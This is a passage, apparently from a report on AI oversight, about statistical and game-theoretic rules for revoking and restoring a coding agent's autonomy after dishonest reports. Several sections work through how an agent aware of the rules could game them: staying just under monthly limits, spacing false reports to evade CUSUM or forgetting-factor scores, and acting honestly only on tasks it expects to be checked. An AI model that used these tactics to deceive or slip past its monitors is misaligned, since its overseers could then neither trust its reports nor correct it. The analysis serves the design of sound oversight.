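Wald's test assumes that the agent stays either acceptable or unacceptable from the first task to the last. But an agent can change suddenly when the developer updates the model, the company rewrites the instructions, or the agent starts a new kind of work. The record from before such a change is evidence only about the earlier setup.

Suppose the company never stops the running total, and the agent completes 1,000 clean tasks. The total is then −9.05. If an update makes the agent dishonest, it would take six dishonest acts in a row to reach the revocation boundary, because the old version's clean record still counts in the new version's favor.

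E. S. Page's solution, from 1954, was to stop the total from ever falling below zero. The resulting procedure, the CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), follows one line of arithmetic:

new total = max(0, old total + evidence from the latest task)

An agent with 1,000 clean tasks has a total of zero, the same as an agent on its first day. With the boundary still at 4.554, three acts trigger revocation if no more than about 260 clean tasks fall between the first and the last. A single act stops counting after 255 clean tasks, or about five and a half weeks. In practice, this is close to revoking autonomy after three acts within any 260 tasks, so a deployer can use a fixed number of acts if it applies within a set window of tasks.

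Page's CUSUM rule uses past observations, while Walter Shewhart's older control chart uses only the newest one. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) attributes the CUSUM's advantage to this difference and notes that the gain is largest when the change is small. If each observation is a single task, Shewhart's chart can only revoke autonomy after the first dishonest act or never revoke it.

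The CUSUM has no lower boundary, so it never clears the agent and will produce a false alarm if it runs long enough. The company can control the average time between false alarms. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) guarantees that with a boundary of b, this average is at least e^b observations. For a boundary of 4.554, that is only 95 tasks, or less than half a month. But the guarantee is very loose when acts are rare. Calculating the average directly for this example gives roughly 33,000 tasks, or about 14 years. Deployers should therefore simulate their own case before raising the boundary to satisfy the formula.

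If the agent's rate of dishonest acts jumps from 1 per 1,000 tasks to 1 per 100, this CUSUM takes about 330 tasks on average to raise an alarm, and the agent commits about three dishonest acts in that time. A higher boundary would make false alarms rarer but detection slower. The shortest achievable delay grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms, divided by the average evidence per task after the change (0.0141 here). Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore adds about 160 tasks of delay, which seems acceptable for an agent that fixes minor bugs but not for one that merges payment code.

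### Shiryaev's rule and the cost of delay

The CUSUM takes no account of how likely a change is. Albert Shiryaev's Bayesian version, from the 1960s, does. It starts with a probability that the agent turns bad at each task, and it minimizes an explicit loss:

probability of a false alarm + λ × expected delay in tasks

The constant λ is the cost of letting a changed agent do one more task, as a fraction of the cost of a false alarm. If a false alarm costs $20,000 and each extra task costs $100 in expected damage, λ is 0.005. When the chance of a change is the same at every task, the best possible rule is to revoke once the probability that the agent has changed passes a threshold. In Halme and Koivunen's update, the deployer raises this probability slightly before each task, to allow for a change that has just happened, and applies Bayes' rule after the task.

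Suppose the company expects a change about once every 2,000 tasks. After a long run without dishonest acts, the probability that the agent has already changed settles at about 5.5% rather than zero, because a recent change might not have led to a dishonest act yet. One dishonest act then raises it to 37%, and a second on the next task raises it to 85%.

The company can also adjust its estimate of the chance that the agent has changed when it knows of a relevant event, such as a model update. If it thinks an update has a 5% chance of making the agent unacceptable, a dishonest act on the first task afterward raises that probability to 53% instead of 37%. This quantifies the common intuition that a new version should be on probation.

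The threshold that minimizes the loss usually has to be calculated numerically. A company that prefers to limit the error directly can set the threshold at 90%. If its assumptions about the rates are right, the chance of an alarm before any change is then at most 10%. In a simulation by Halme and Koivunen, with every method tuned to the same average time between false alarms, the CUSUM had the shortest worst-case delay, but Shiryaev's rule reacted faster to changes that came later. The CUSUM is the safer choice for a company that can't say how often agents change.

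Shiryaev's loss grows by the same amount with every task of delay, but some harm compounds, as when later code builds on a concealed fault. For such cases the review describes a CUSUM that adds a small constant at every step. If each further task of delay does 0.5% more harm than the one before, the constant is about 0.005, which cancels more than half of what a clean task subtracts from the statistic. Offsetting a single dishonest act then takes about 570 clean tasks, compared with 255 without the constant.

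### E-processes and Ville's inequality

An e-process is a running measure of evidence whose false-alarm guarantee holds however often anyone checks it. Ramdas and colleagues explain it as a series of bets. A sceptic starts with $1 and bets on each task that the agent is not acceptable, at odds that would be fair or unfavourable to the sceptic if the agent were acceptable. If the sceptic's $1 grows to a large sum, that is good evidence that the agent is not acceptable.

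In the company's case, a dishonest act multiplies the sceptic's money by 10 and a clean task multiplies it by 0.991. If the agent's true rate is 1 dishonest act per 1,000 tasks, the average multiplier is 0.001 × 10 + 0.999 × 0.991, which is 1 after rounding, so the sceptic can't expect to gain. If the true rate is lower, the sceptic loses money on average. The guarantee therefore covers every rate up to 1 per 1,000.

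Under Ville's inequality, published by Jean Ville in 1939, the chance that the sceptic's money ever reaches 1/a dollars is at most a if the agent is acceptable. This is because a gambler who starts a fair game with $1 and plans to quit at $100 still has, on average, no more than $1. If the gambler reached $100 more than one time in 100, the average would be above $1. So a company that revokes the agent's autonomy when the e-process reaches 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever doing so if the agent is acceptable, even if it checks after every task for years.

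For two fixed rates, the e-process is the likelihood ratio from Wald's test. Its threshold of 100 matches the test's strict upper boundary of 4.605, which is the natural logarithm of 100. Two dishonest acts reach the threshold only if they occur on the first two tasks, and three reach it only if there have been at most 254 clean tasks. Unlike with Wald's test, the company doesn't have to plan when to stop. It can pause, resume or extend the checks for any reason, and the limit still holds.

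E-processes also help when the company doesn't know how often a bad agent would act dishonestly. The sceptic can split the dollar, betting 50 cents on a rate of 1 in 100 and 50 cents on 1 in 20. After three dishonest acts and 47 clean tasks, a full dollar bet on 1 in 100 would have grown to about $650, and one bet on 1 in 20 to about $11,800. The split dollar grows to about $6,200. It always ends up with at least half of what a full dollar on the better bet would have become.

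Another approach is to estimate the agent's rate of dishonest acts from its past tasks and bet on that estimate. After a clean record the plain estimate is zero, and a sceptic who bets everything on zero loses it all at the first dishonest act. The total then stays at zero, whatever evidence follows. Ramdas and colleagues recommend smoothing the estimate so that it never gives a possible event zero probability.

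An e-process has the same weakness as Wald's total when the agent can change. After 1,000 clean tasks, the sceptic has about a hundredth of a cent left. The company can restart the bet with a new dollar at every model update, but each restart has a 1% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one false alarm could reach nearly 10% over ten updates. To keep that chance within 1%, the company would need to wait until the sceptic has $1,000 after each restart.

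### Where the rules fail

All these methods depend on the rates the company enters. An agent that commits 1 dishonest act per 255 tasks has a rate between the two used in Wald's test, so on average its running total neither rises nor falls. The test would revoke its autonomy about 36% of the time, after an average of about 770 tasks. That may be tolerable if the company doesn't much mind whether such an agent keeps its autonomy, but it is a serious problem if ordinary, acceptable agents turn out to commit dishonest acts at this rate.

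If an acceptable rate of 1 per 1,000 is the most dishonesty the company will tolerate, it can set the figure by policy. If the rate is supposed to describe how often good agents act dishonestly, the company has to measure it. To be 95% confident that a trusted agent's rate is below 1 per 1,000, engineers would have to check about 3,000 tasks and find no dishonest acts. The agent in the example would take 15 months to do that many tasks. The company always has to measure a monitor's rate of false flags.

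*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) handles this uncertainty by using an upper bound on the normal rate instead of an estimate, and by adding to the false-alarm limit the chance that the bound is wrong. The guarantee still requires the same prompt mix, model and serving software as during calibration. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026), which applies e-processes to AI agents, also has to learn the relevant distributions from labelled examples. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tested a version that relied on Ville's threshold with learned distributions, and that version exceeded its false-alarm limit on one of two models at the strictest settings.

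Dependence between dishonest acts can distort a test's results more than small errors in the assumed rates. Wald's test assumes that observations are independent. An e-process makes the somewhat weaker assumption that an acceptable agent's chance of a dishonest act on the next task never exceeds 1 in 1,000, whatever has happened so far. Clustered acts violate both assumptions. Suppose an acceptable agent averages 1 act per 1,000 tasks, but the acts come in threes because each confusing instruction affects three tasks in a row. One cluster in the first 263 tasks is then enough for revocation, and the false-alarm rate of Wald's test rises from under half a percent to about 9%.

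BSI's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes*, an international standard used in factory inspection, recommends that if one condition may cause several faults in an item, the inspector should record only whether the item conforms. Under this rule, three false statements in one report by the coding agent would count as one dishonest act. By extension, the company could count ten false reports that result from one bad instruction as a single act.

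Unobserved acts are the hardest problem. Randomly checking 50 tasks a month preserves the error limits but makes the test take four times as long in calendar time. An unacceptable agent would then work for an average of about seven months before a decision, and commit about 14 dishonest acts in that time. Imperfect checking is worse if the company doesn't allow for it. If the log comparison catches only half of all dishonest acts, an agent with a rate of 1 per 100 looks like one with a rate of 1 per 200, and the chance that the test clears it rises from 5% to about 43%. A company that knows the comparison misses half of dishonest acts can halve both rates in its calculation. A caught act still adds 2.303, but clean tasks count for half as much, so clearing an agent with no recorded acts takes 662 tasks instead of 330.

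No such correction is possible if the agent's dishonest acts never reach the log, or if the agent can tell which tasks someone will check and acts honestly on those. Wald's test would clear such an agent after 330 tasks, the same number as for a perfectly honest one.

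## What reputation systems and repeated games say about agents that adapt

The statistical rules assume that an agent behaves the same whatever the rule is. If the agent adjusts to the rule, it can treat a fixed limit as an allowance. Suppose the software company checks all 200 reports a month and revokes the agent's autonomy at the third dishonest act in a calendar month. The agent gains 1 point from each false report, because it finishes the task sooner, and loses 20 points if its autonomy is revoked. An agent that knows the limit therefore files two false reports every month and keeps its autonomy, even though 1 act per 100 tasks is the rate the company considers unacceptable. An agent that acted dishonestly at the same average rate but at random would have a 99% chance of losing its autonomy within a year.

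An agent can get away with more dishonest acts when the company checks only some of its reports. If the company checks 50 of the 200 reports at random, the agent's best strategy is to commit four dishonest acts a month, because the chance that the company catches three of them is only about 5%. A limit over a moving window is harder to exploit than one that resets each month, but an agent could still commit about nine dishonest acts a year without triggering the CUSUM rule by spacing them at least 255 tasks apart.

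### The beta reputation system

Online marketplaces have long had to score sellers who know how the scoring works. Jøsang and Ismail proposed a statistical method for this in *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002), and some software for controlling AI agents now uses similar scores. The method starts from the assumption that every possible rate of good conduct is equally likely. After a good acts and b bad ones, the probability density of a rate p is proportional to p^a × (1 − p)^b, which is a beta distribution. Its mean is the score:

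score = (a + 1) / (a + b + 2)

A newcomer scores 0.5, and a seller with seven good sales and one bad one scores 0.8. Written as odds, the score is (a + 1) to (b + 1), where a is the number of good acts and b the number of bad ones. Another bad act raises the second number by one, so restoring the old odds takes (a + 1)/(b + 1) more good acts.

| Good acts | Bad acts | Score | Good acts needed to offset the next bad one |
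|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 47 | 3 | 0.923 | 12 |
| 199 | 0 | 0.995 | 200 |
| 999 | 0 | 0.999 | 1,000 |

In Wald's test, by contrast, about 254 clean tasks offset a dishonest act whatever the agent's record. Under the beta score, agents with long clean records need the most good acts to recover from a dishonest one, but they are also the furthest from losing autonomy. If the company revokes autonomy when the score falls below 0.98, an agent with 999 good acts can submit 19 false reports in a row and stay above the threshold.

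Jøsang and Ismail's remedy is a forgetting factor, which multiplies the old counts by a number below 1 with each new act. With a factor of 0.99, the counts can never total more than 100, so even a perfect record scores at most 0.990. One false report then lowers the score to 0.980, just above the line, and a second soon afterwards takes it below. The agent can no longer build up enough credit to offset 19 bad acts. But forgetting also helps the agent, because a bad act loses 90% of its weight after about 230 tasks. An agent that knew the formula could submit one false report every 320 tasks or so indefinitely.

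A count also doesn't reflect what each task was worth. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings through honest sales and by praising each other. A coding agent could similarly build up a good score by correcting 500 spelling errors, then file one false report about payment code, and its score would fall only from 0.998 to 0.996.

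The system allows for this by giving valuable transactions more weight. If each spelling correction counts as 0.02 of an act and the payment task as 10, the same false report lowers the score from 0.917 to 0.5. The new score is a much better measure of what happened, but it comes after the damage. To prevent it, the company would have to ignore the spelling corrections when deciding whether the agent may merge payment code on its own, and let the agent earn that permission through payment merges that an engineer approves. The company should also give little weight to praise from other copies of the same model, for the same reason eBay buyers should have discounted the sellers' praise of each other.

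### Punishing an agent on noisy evidence

In a repeated game, the same parties deal with each other many times, so each can respond to what the other did before. Several classic results cover the deployer's situation, where one party sees the other's conduct only through an unreliable signal.

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models cartels, groups of firms that agree to keep output low and prices high. Each firm can secretly sell more than it promised. The others see only the market price, and a low price may mean either that someone cheated or that demand was weak. In the model, when the price falls below a set level, every firm goes back to ordinary competition for a fixed period, after which the cartel resumes. This threat deters cheating, so only weak demand ever triggers the punishment. The firms punish each other knowing that nobody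 cheated, because cheating would become profitable if they stopped.

If a rule deterred dishonesty completely, every revocation under it would be a false alarm. So a deployer that finds none of the past year's revocations were deserved can't conclude from this alone that the rule was useless. But it can ask whether milder penalties would have deterred dishonesty just as well.

When evidence is noisy, temporary suspension often works better than permanent revocation. The monitor described earlier flags 80% of dishonest reports and 0.4% of honest ones. If a single flag ended the agent's autonomy for good, an honest agent would have a 55% chance of losing it in the first month. Now suppose a false report is worth as much to the agent as ten tasks of autonomy. Suspending the agent for 14 tasks after each flag, or about two days, makes false reports unprofitable, and an honest agent spends only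 about 5% of its time under suspension. A longer suspension would increase that share and isn't needed for deterrence.

Under a forgiving policy, how much time an honest agent spends suspended depends on the monitor. If the monitor caught only 10% of dishonest reports, each suspension would have to last about 180 tasks to have the same effect, and an honest agent would be suspended about 42% of the time. Improving the monitor may then help more than adjusting the penalty.

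David Pearce argues in a 1992 survey, quoted in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), that it is usually more efficient to punish severely but only on the most telling evidence. A milder punishment has to apply to more signals to deter equally well, and the extra signals are worse at separating good conduct from bad. *Dynamic Monitoring Design* (Wong, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion for a principal who can choose how to monitor. The best scheme for sustaining effort uses rare, informative bad news that leads to immediate termination, and the news becomes rarer and more precise over time. For the coding agent, an altered log might justify revocation the first time it happens, while an unconfirmed flag would justify only a short suspension.

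### Reviews over a period

Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, considered an employer who can see whether each piece of work succeeds but not how hard the worker tried. The employer pays the agreed wage for R periods whatever happens, then counts the successes. If a worker who tries properly succeeds with probability â, the worker passes when

successes ≥ R × â − B

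where B is a margin for bad luck. A worker who fails gets worse terms for a fixed number of periods and then starts again with a clean record.

Radner's scheme works because the margin, B, grows faster than the square root of the review length, R, but more slowly than R itself. Chance variation in the number of successes grows with the square root of R, so as reviews get longer, a diligent worker almost never fails, while the margin becomes too small a share of the total to cover a lazy worker's shortfall. Radner proves that if both parties care enough about the future, the scheme can come as close as they like to the result they would get if the employer could see everything.

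In the company's case, a review of 200 fully checked tasks with revocation at the third dishonest act would catch an agent with a steady rate of 1 dishonest act per 100 tasks only 32% of the time. A review of 2,000 tasks with revocation at the ninth act would catch it 99.8% of the time, and would wrongly revoke an agent with a rate of 1 per 1,000 only about 0.02% of the time. But the longer review would take ten months, and penalties that distant deter less because the agent may give them little weight.

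Radner's scheme has the same flaw as the monthly limit. A worker who has already met the quota, or has fallen too far behind to meet it, has no reason to try for the rest of the period. Radner suggests sharing the gains from extra successes and making the penalty longer the further the worker falls short, but he did not establish whether these changes are optimal. If the penalty grew with every act, the coding agent would at least face a larger penalty for four false reports in a month than for three.

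The rule can be simple. *On the complexity of repeated principal agent games* (Cho, 1995) finds that in a version of Radner's game where neither party discounts the future, a linear running score with a single threshold can achieve nearly everything that more elaborate strategies can.

### When people forgive

Experiments with people also support some patience when signals are noisy. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012), 384 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. In the main conditions, a computer switched one move in eight to its opposite, and the other player couldn't tell which moves had been switched. Where the gains from cooperation were large enough to sustain it, players went on cooperating in 63–77% of the rounds right after their partner's first defection.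 In comparable games without errors, they did so in 13–42%.

Players using the successful strategies did not retaliate after the first defection, and several common strategies called for retaliation only after two or three. Many players also went back to cooperating after a punishment. FORRT's replication database records one attempt to repeat this study, *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, and the attempt succeeded.

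This is the best support in the literature for something like a three-strikes rule, but it depends on the conditions. The error rate was high, at one in eight. When the benefit of cooperation was only 1.5 times what the cooperator gave up, players who always defected earned the most, so patience was worthwhile only if the relationship was valuable enough. The players also had roughly equal power and could punish each other, unlike a company and its coding agent.

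*Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (2019) analyses strategies that treat a partner as good until the partner has K recorded defections, when cooperative acts are sometimes recorded as defections by mistake. If records are permanent, these strategies have the same flaw as a lifetime limit of three acts. With the company's monitor and a K of 3, an honest agent would lose its good standing after an average of 750 tasks. A company that wants to keep good agents for years has to let old flags expire, or investigate flags and remove the false ones.

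### Why good reputations wear out

The results so far are mostly about deterrence, or how the rule affects whether an agent behaves well or badly. The company may also be unsure what kind of agent it has. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) combines the two questions. In its model, a long-lived player is either committed, always taking the same action, or normal, choosing whatever benefits it most. A series of short-lived partners see only noisy signals of what the player does. A normal player can gain by imitating the committed one, at least for a while.

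The imitation can't last, because each new signal changes the partners' beliefs less as they become more certain about the player. A single small lapse eventually does almost no damage to the player's reputation. If the company is 90% sure that its agent is acceptable, one dishonest act with a likelihood ratio of 10 lowers that to 47%. If it is 99.9% sure, the same act lowers it only to 99%. A normal player exploits this, and its many small lapses together reveal that it isn't committed. Cripps and colleagues prove that the partners almost surely learn the player's type eventually, unless the committed player's action is one that a normal player would choose anyway.

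The theorem depends on imperfect monitoring. If partners could see every action, the first lapse would expose the player, and fear of exposure could sustain good conduct forever. In a follow-up paper, *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004), the reputation also disappears when the player can't observe the partners' beliefs.

This gives deployers a reason not to be nearly certain that an agent is honest, even after a long clean record. Cripps and colleagues suggest that lasting reputations need some source of fresh doubt, such as the possibility that the player's type changes. Shiryaev's rule provides this doubt by never letting the probability that the agent has changed fall to zero, and a forgetting factor has a similar effect. With either method, a single dishonest act still counts heavily against the agent, however long it has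 behaved well.

### New identities

Reputation works only if the record stays attached to whoever earned it. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) models an online community whose members play a prisoner's dilemma with random partners and can change their names freely. Punishing anyone who defected in the previous round is enough to sustain cooperation when names are fixed, but a player who can change names can defect and come back as a stranger.

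One solution is for everyone to stop cooperating for good after any defection by anyone. In theory this makes defection pointless, but one malicious member or one accidental defection ends cooperation for everyone. A solution that survives mistakes is to let established members sometimes take advantage of newcomers, so that starting over under a new name is worse than keeping the old one. Friedman and Resnick prove that when mistakes are rare but the community is large enough for some to be happening all the time, no other equilibrium does much better. The community loses a fraction α/(2 − α) of the value of full cooperation, where α is the share of members who leave each round. If a tenth leave, the loss is about 5%. However, Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Robust Cooperation with First-Order Information*, show that cooperation in strict equilibrium is impossible if players see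 only their partner's own past actions and can erase their own records.

An AI agent usually can't rename itself, but its developer can release the same weights under a new product name. The model's behavior doesn't change, so its whole record should carry over, as it should between sessions and copies. It is harder to decide how much should carry over after retraining. Suppose the company is 91% sure that the old version was unacceptable, and believes that retraining had an 80% chance of fixing the problem. The new version then starts with at least an 18% probability of being unacceptable. Treating it as a fresh start would discard most of what the company had learned, because the company would give it the same 1% probability as a model it knew nothing about. One more dishonest act would raise the 18% to 69%, but the 1% to only 9%.

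A model trained from scratch shares fewer causes of dishonesty with its predecessor, but it may still share the developer's data and methods. The company should weigh the predecessor's dishonest acts by how likely it thinks their cause is to have survived, which requires knowing how the new model was made. For the same reason, a good record shouldn't pass unchanged to a new version.

Friedman and Resnick discuss alternatives to dues, including entry fees, which discourage new names but also keep out honest people who can't afford them. They prefer an intermediary that gives each person one permanent pseudonym per community without revealing who is behind it. For AI models, the equivalent might be an identifier tied to the weights, with a record of which earlier model each new one came from. Without such an identifier and record, a company can impose dues by requiring approval for the first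 50 merges of every version. If versions change every 400 tasks, an eighth of the agent's work would need approval, which is a heavy burden on good models that get frequent updates.

### How far this applies to AI agents

The players in these models know the rules, remember their own past and care about the future. A threat of revocation can change an agent's conduct only if the agent weighs consequences or its developer trains it on those consequences, and training against flags may teach it to conceal dishonest acts instead of avoiding them. An agent that starts each session with no memory of the last one can't limit itself to two false reports a month unless it can look up how many times it has been flagged. Revoking such an agent's autonomy removes a source of harm but doesn't deter dishonesty, and the statistical rules apply with little change.

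People around the agent adapt too. A developer that loses customers after three confirmed dishonest acts has a reason to fix the model, but also to make the model's reports too vague to contradict. An engineer who likes the agent may stop confirming flags after the second.

In Radner's equilibrium, the employer keeps its promises because the worker would otherwise stop making an effort for a while. No company wants its coding agent to retaliate like this. But Radner also notes that the scheme comes close to the ideal if the employer can bind itself in advance, which a written policy could do.

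### Secret checks and published rules

If an agent would stay just below a limit it knows, the company might keep the limit secret. Suppose the company checks every report and picks the limit at random each month from one, two and three. The agent then has a one-in-three chance of losing 20 points for its first dishonest act, so if it weighs this risk, it commits none instead of two.

The random limit makes revocation much more likely for acceptable agents. An agent that commits 1 dishonest act per 1,000 tasks has about a 56% chance of revocation over a year, compared with about 1.4% under a fixed limit of three. A secret limit that stays at three avoids this problem, but it may not stay secret for long if many copies of the agent, or its developer, can see when revocations happen. The theoretical gain from secrecy is also modest. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*,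 compared schemes in which only the principal sees how the agent is performing with schemes in which both do. Secrecy makes more outcomes possible, but under a condition on how well signals reveal conduct, the inefficiency of both kinds of scheme shrinks at a rate of the same order as the parties become more patient.

There is a stronger case for making the checks themselves unpredictable. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, found that an inspector who mainly wants information should schedule reviews, while one who mainly wants to create incentives should inspect at random, with a constant chance of inspection at any moment, so that no time is safe.

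When a company can't check an agent's reports often enough to deter dishonesty all the time, uneven checking may help. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, show that irregular bursts of heavy policing can be part of an optimal strategy, and they found support for this in Belgian police data on speeding. Suppose an agent reports honestly only if it expects the company to check at least 40% of its reports, and the company can check only 20%. Spreading the checks evenly would deter no dishonesty. If the company instead checks 40% of reports in half the weeks, and announces each of those weeks as it starts, the agent will report honestly in those weeks. But the agent also learns which weeks have no checks, so this schedule is a poor way to find out how it behaves when it isn't being checked.

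*Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) offers a better argument for predictable inspections. In its model, the agent can report its own failures to comply, and the principal gets the most compliance by inspecting at fixed intervals and pausing inspections while the agent is admitting to a problem. When an agent can disclose failures, the rule has to encourage it to do so. A coding agent that writes "I did not run the tests" has not acted dishonestly, and the company should penalize it less than it would for a false report. The lighter penalty can encourage disclosure only if the agent, or whoever trains it, knows the rule.

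The company can combine the two approaches. It can publish what counts as a dishonest act and what follows from one, but pick the reports to check at random after the agent has submitted them. It should also attach some consequence to the first confirmed act. If it checks a quarter of the reports, a false report has a negative expected value for the agent whenever the agent loses more than 4 points for being caught. A few weeks of required approval for merges might be enough, without the 20-point loss from full revocation. An acceptable agent would have about a 45% chance of facing that restriction at least once in a year, which is tolerable only if the company lifts it on schedule.

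## Experiments with rules that cut and restore an AI agent's authority

Researchers have started to test rules that cut and restore an AI agent's authority, usually one part at a time. Some experiments stop a real agent partway through a task, while others move a simulated agent up and down a scale of authority. No published experiment seems to have given a real agent standing authority, cut it after dishonest acts and later restored it. Most existing tests also concern mistakes or unsafe actions rather than dishonesty.

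### Stopping an agent in the middle of a task

Sadhuka and colleagues tested their e-process method, e-valuator, on real language models. The method is designed to stop an agent's run early if the run is going to end in a wrong answer. After each step, a second model, called a verifier, scores how likely the run is to succeed. E-valuator uses labelled examples to estimate how the scores of failed and successful runs differ, then converts the scores so far into a likelihood ratio. To set the boundary for stopping a run, it takes the highest ratio that each successful run in a separate sample reached and uses a value that only the permitted share of successful runs should exceed.

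The tests used three sets of maths problems and three sets of other questions, including medical ones. Two of the three agents called tools, and the third, Claude Sonnet 4, reasoned step by step. For HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the researchers allowed each rule to stop up to 40% of successful runs.

| Rule | Successful runs wrongly stopped | Failed runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
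| Verifier's raw score | 60% | 84% |
| Learned likelihood ratio with a threshold based on Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| One threshold on the score, set from successful runs | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

E-valuator stayed within its limit on all six datasets. Wherever another rule caught more failures, it did so by exceeding the limit.

Recalibrating the verifier so that its probabilities were accurate did not solve the problem. Sadhuka and colleagues explain why with a hypothetical example in which a verifier correctly gives 9,900 runs a 0.5% chance of success and another 100 runs a 50% chance. About 50 runs in each group succeed. A rule that stops only runs with less than a 1% chance of success would still stop about half of the successful runs.

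A 40% false-alarm rate may be tolerable when the user can restart the task, but not when the penalty is revocation. Stricter limits on false alarms require more data. With the researchers' settings, a 1% limit requires at least 765 successful runs just to set the boundary, and the coding agent would need nearly four months to produce that many runs, all of which must be checked.

Schirmer and colleagues then compared two versions of e-valuator with a much simpler rule, which raises an alarm the first time the verifier's score falls below a fixed threshold. They tested the methods on maths solutions from Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and Mistral-7B, which solved 26%, and on two collections of harmful outputs. The simple rule caught bad outputs roughly as well and raised its alarms earlier, about halfway through the wrong maths solutions.

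This seems to contradict the HotpotQA result, where a single threshold caught fewer than half as many failures as e-valuator. Part of that gap arose because the threshold used only 12 points of its 40-point allowance. The quality of the verifiers probably matters too. Those in the e-valuator tests were weak, and on one dataset the verifier ranked a successful run above a failed one only 59% of the time. Combining several scores helps more when each one is weak evidence than when a single bad score is nearly decisive.

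Schirmer and colleagues also found that the signal could matter more than the rule. When they replaced a specialised verifier with Mistral's confidence in its own words, detection fell from over 90% to about 50% at the same false-alarm limit. The software company gets a strong signal from comparing reports with the log, so a simple count of confirmed acts may work nearly as well as a more complex test. Unconfirmed flags are a weak signal, so the company has to accumulate them before acting.

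Both studies covered short runs. Over years of work, even a good agent would eventually cross a fixed threshold, just as it would eventually reach a lifetime limit of three dishonest acts.

### Cutting authority at once and restoring it slowly

Many people would want a rule to take authority away quickly and give it back slowly. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, tested such a rule, called TRAP, on simulated data. At each interval, it combines three estimates of the agent's condition, each between 0 and 1:

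readiness = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

There are six levels of authority, with dividing lines at readiness scores of 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80. TRAP then applies the first of these instructions that fits:

- If readiness has fallen by more than 0.10 since the last interval, cut the agent at once to the level its readiness now supports.
- If readiness is at least 0.05 above the line for the next level, count one good reading. After three in a row, raise the agent one level.
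- Otherwise, leave the level alone and restart the count.

The researchers mainly compared the rule with a symmetric one, which needs three readings in a row to either raise or lower the agent's authority. They ran both rules on the same 100 simulated histories of 100 intervals each. In each history the agent was steady at first, got worse at interval 40 and began to recover at interval 60. The researchers counted how many of those 20 intervals of decline the agent spent with excess authority, meaning a higher level than its readiness supported. A later experiment spread a decline of almost the same size, about 0.31 on average, over several intervals.

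| How the decline arrived | TRAP | Symmetric rule | Authority never changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 0.8 | 9.8 | 19.9 |
| Over 5 intervals | 18.9 | 10.1 | 19.1 |
| Over 10 intervals | 18.2 | 10.3 | 17.9 |
| Over 20 intervals | 15.9 | 9.9 | 15.4 |

Against a sudden decline TRAP was by far the best rule. Against a gradual one it was about as useful as having no rule. It cut authority on only 4 of the 100 histories when the decline took 5 intervals, and on none when it took longer. (The figures fall for longer declines only because readiness takes longer to drop below the level the agent already holds.)

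The first instruction causes the failure because it responds to how fast readiness is falling and ignores how low it is. An agent that loses 0.09 per interval can fall from a typical starting score of about 0.52 to zero in six intervals and keep its level of authority throughout.

Minor dishonest acts can build up in the same way. Suppose the company restricts the coding agent whenever its share of false reports rises by more than 3 percentage points in a month. If the share starts at 2% and rises by 2 points each month, it reaches 24% after a year without ever triggering the rule. The CUSUM would probably have revoked the agent's autonomy in the first month, because it adds up the acts and doesn't need a sudden change. Any rule that detects only sharp deterioration needs to be paired with one that tracks the total.

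Shihab and colleagues suggest adding to TRAP a second trigger based on how low readiness is, but they did not test it. If that trigger worked like the symmetric rule, the agent might still hold excess authority for about half of a gradual decline.

TRAP also began restoring authority sooner than the symmetric rule, contrary to what its design suggests. After a sudden decline, it gave back the first level after an average of 10.7 intervals, compared with 17.1 for the symmetric rule. This is probably because TRAP had sometimes cut the agent one level further, so the first step up required less readiness. Requiring four good readings in a row instead of two delayed this step by only about two intervals. After recovery began, more than half of TRAP's increases in authority came while the trust score was still below 0.60, a threshold the researchers chose for evaluation.

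Under TRAP, two agents in the same condition can also hold different levels of authority indefinitely. For example, a readiness of 0.54 supports level 3, but an agent at level 2 needs at least 0.55 to rise, so it stays at level 2. An agent with the same readiness that declined slowly from a better condition may still be at level 4. In a larger set of ordinary simulated histories, about half of the conditions that occurred more than once appeared at two or more levels of authority. A company using such a rule would struggle to explain to an engineer why one copy of the agent may merge code and an identical copy may not.

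The simulation involved no AI agent. The trust, stability and risk scores were random numbers, and the levels carried no actual permissions. The simulation also left out the kind of false alarms that monitors produce, since its ordinary noise could hardly move readiness by 0.10 in one interval. A real monitor that wrongly flagged a report could easily move readiness that much, and TRAP would then cut a trustworthy agent's authority at once.

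### Demotion after one violation

*SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter way of cutting authority. The system gives every agent and every piece of information a numbered level. Lower numbers mean more trust for agents and more sensitivity for information. An agent that misuses level 2 information immediately moves to level 3, where it can no longer see level 2 information.

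Promotion depends on a beta trust score calculated over the agent's last 100 operations. Jøsang and Ismail proposed a similar score for online sellers. A trusted verifier model may promote the agent by one level if the score exceeds 0.98. For a larger promotion, it must review a longer record of 150 or 200 operations. Operations on sensitive information carry more weight.

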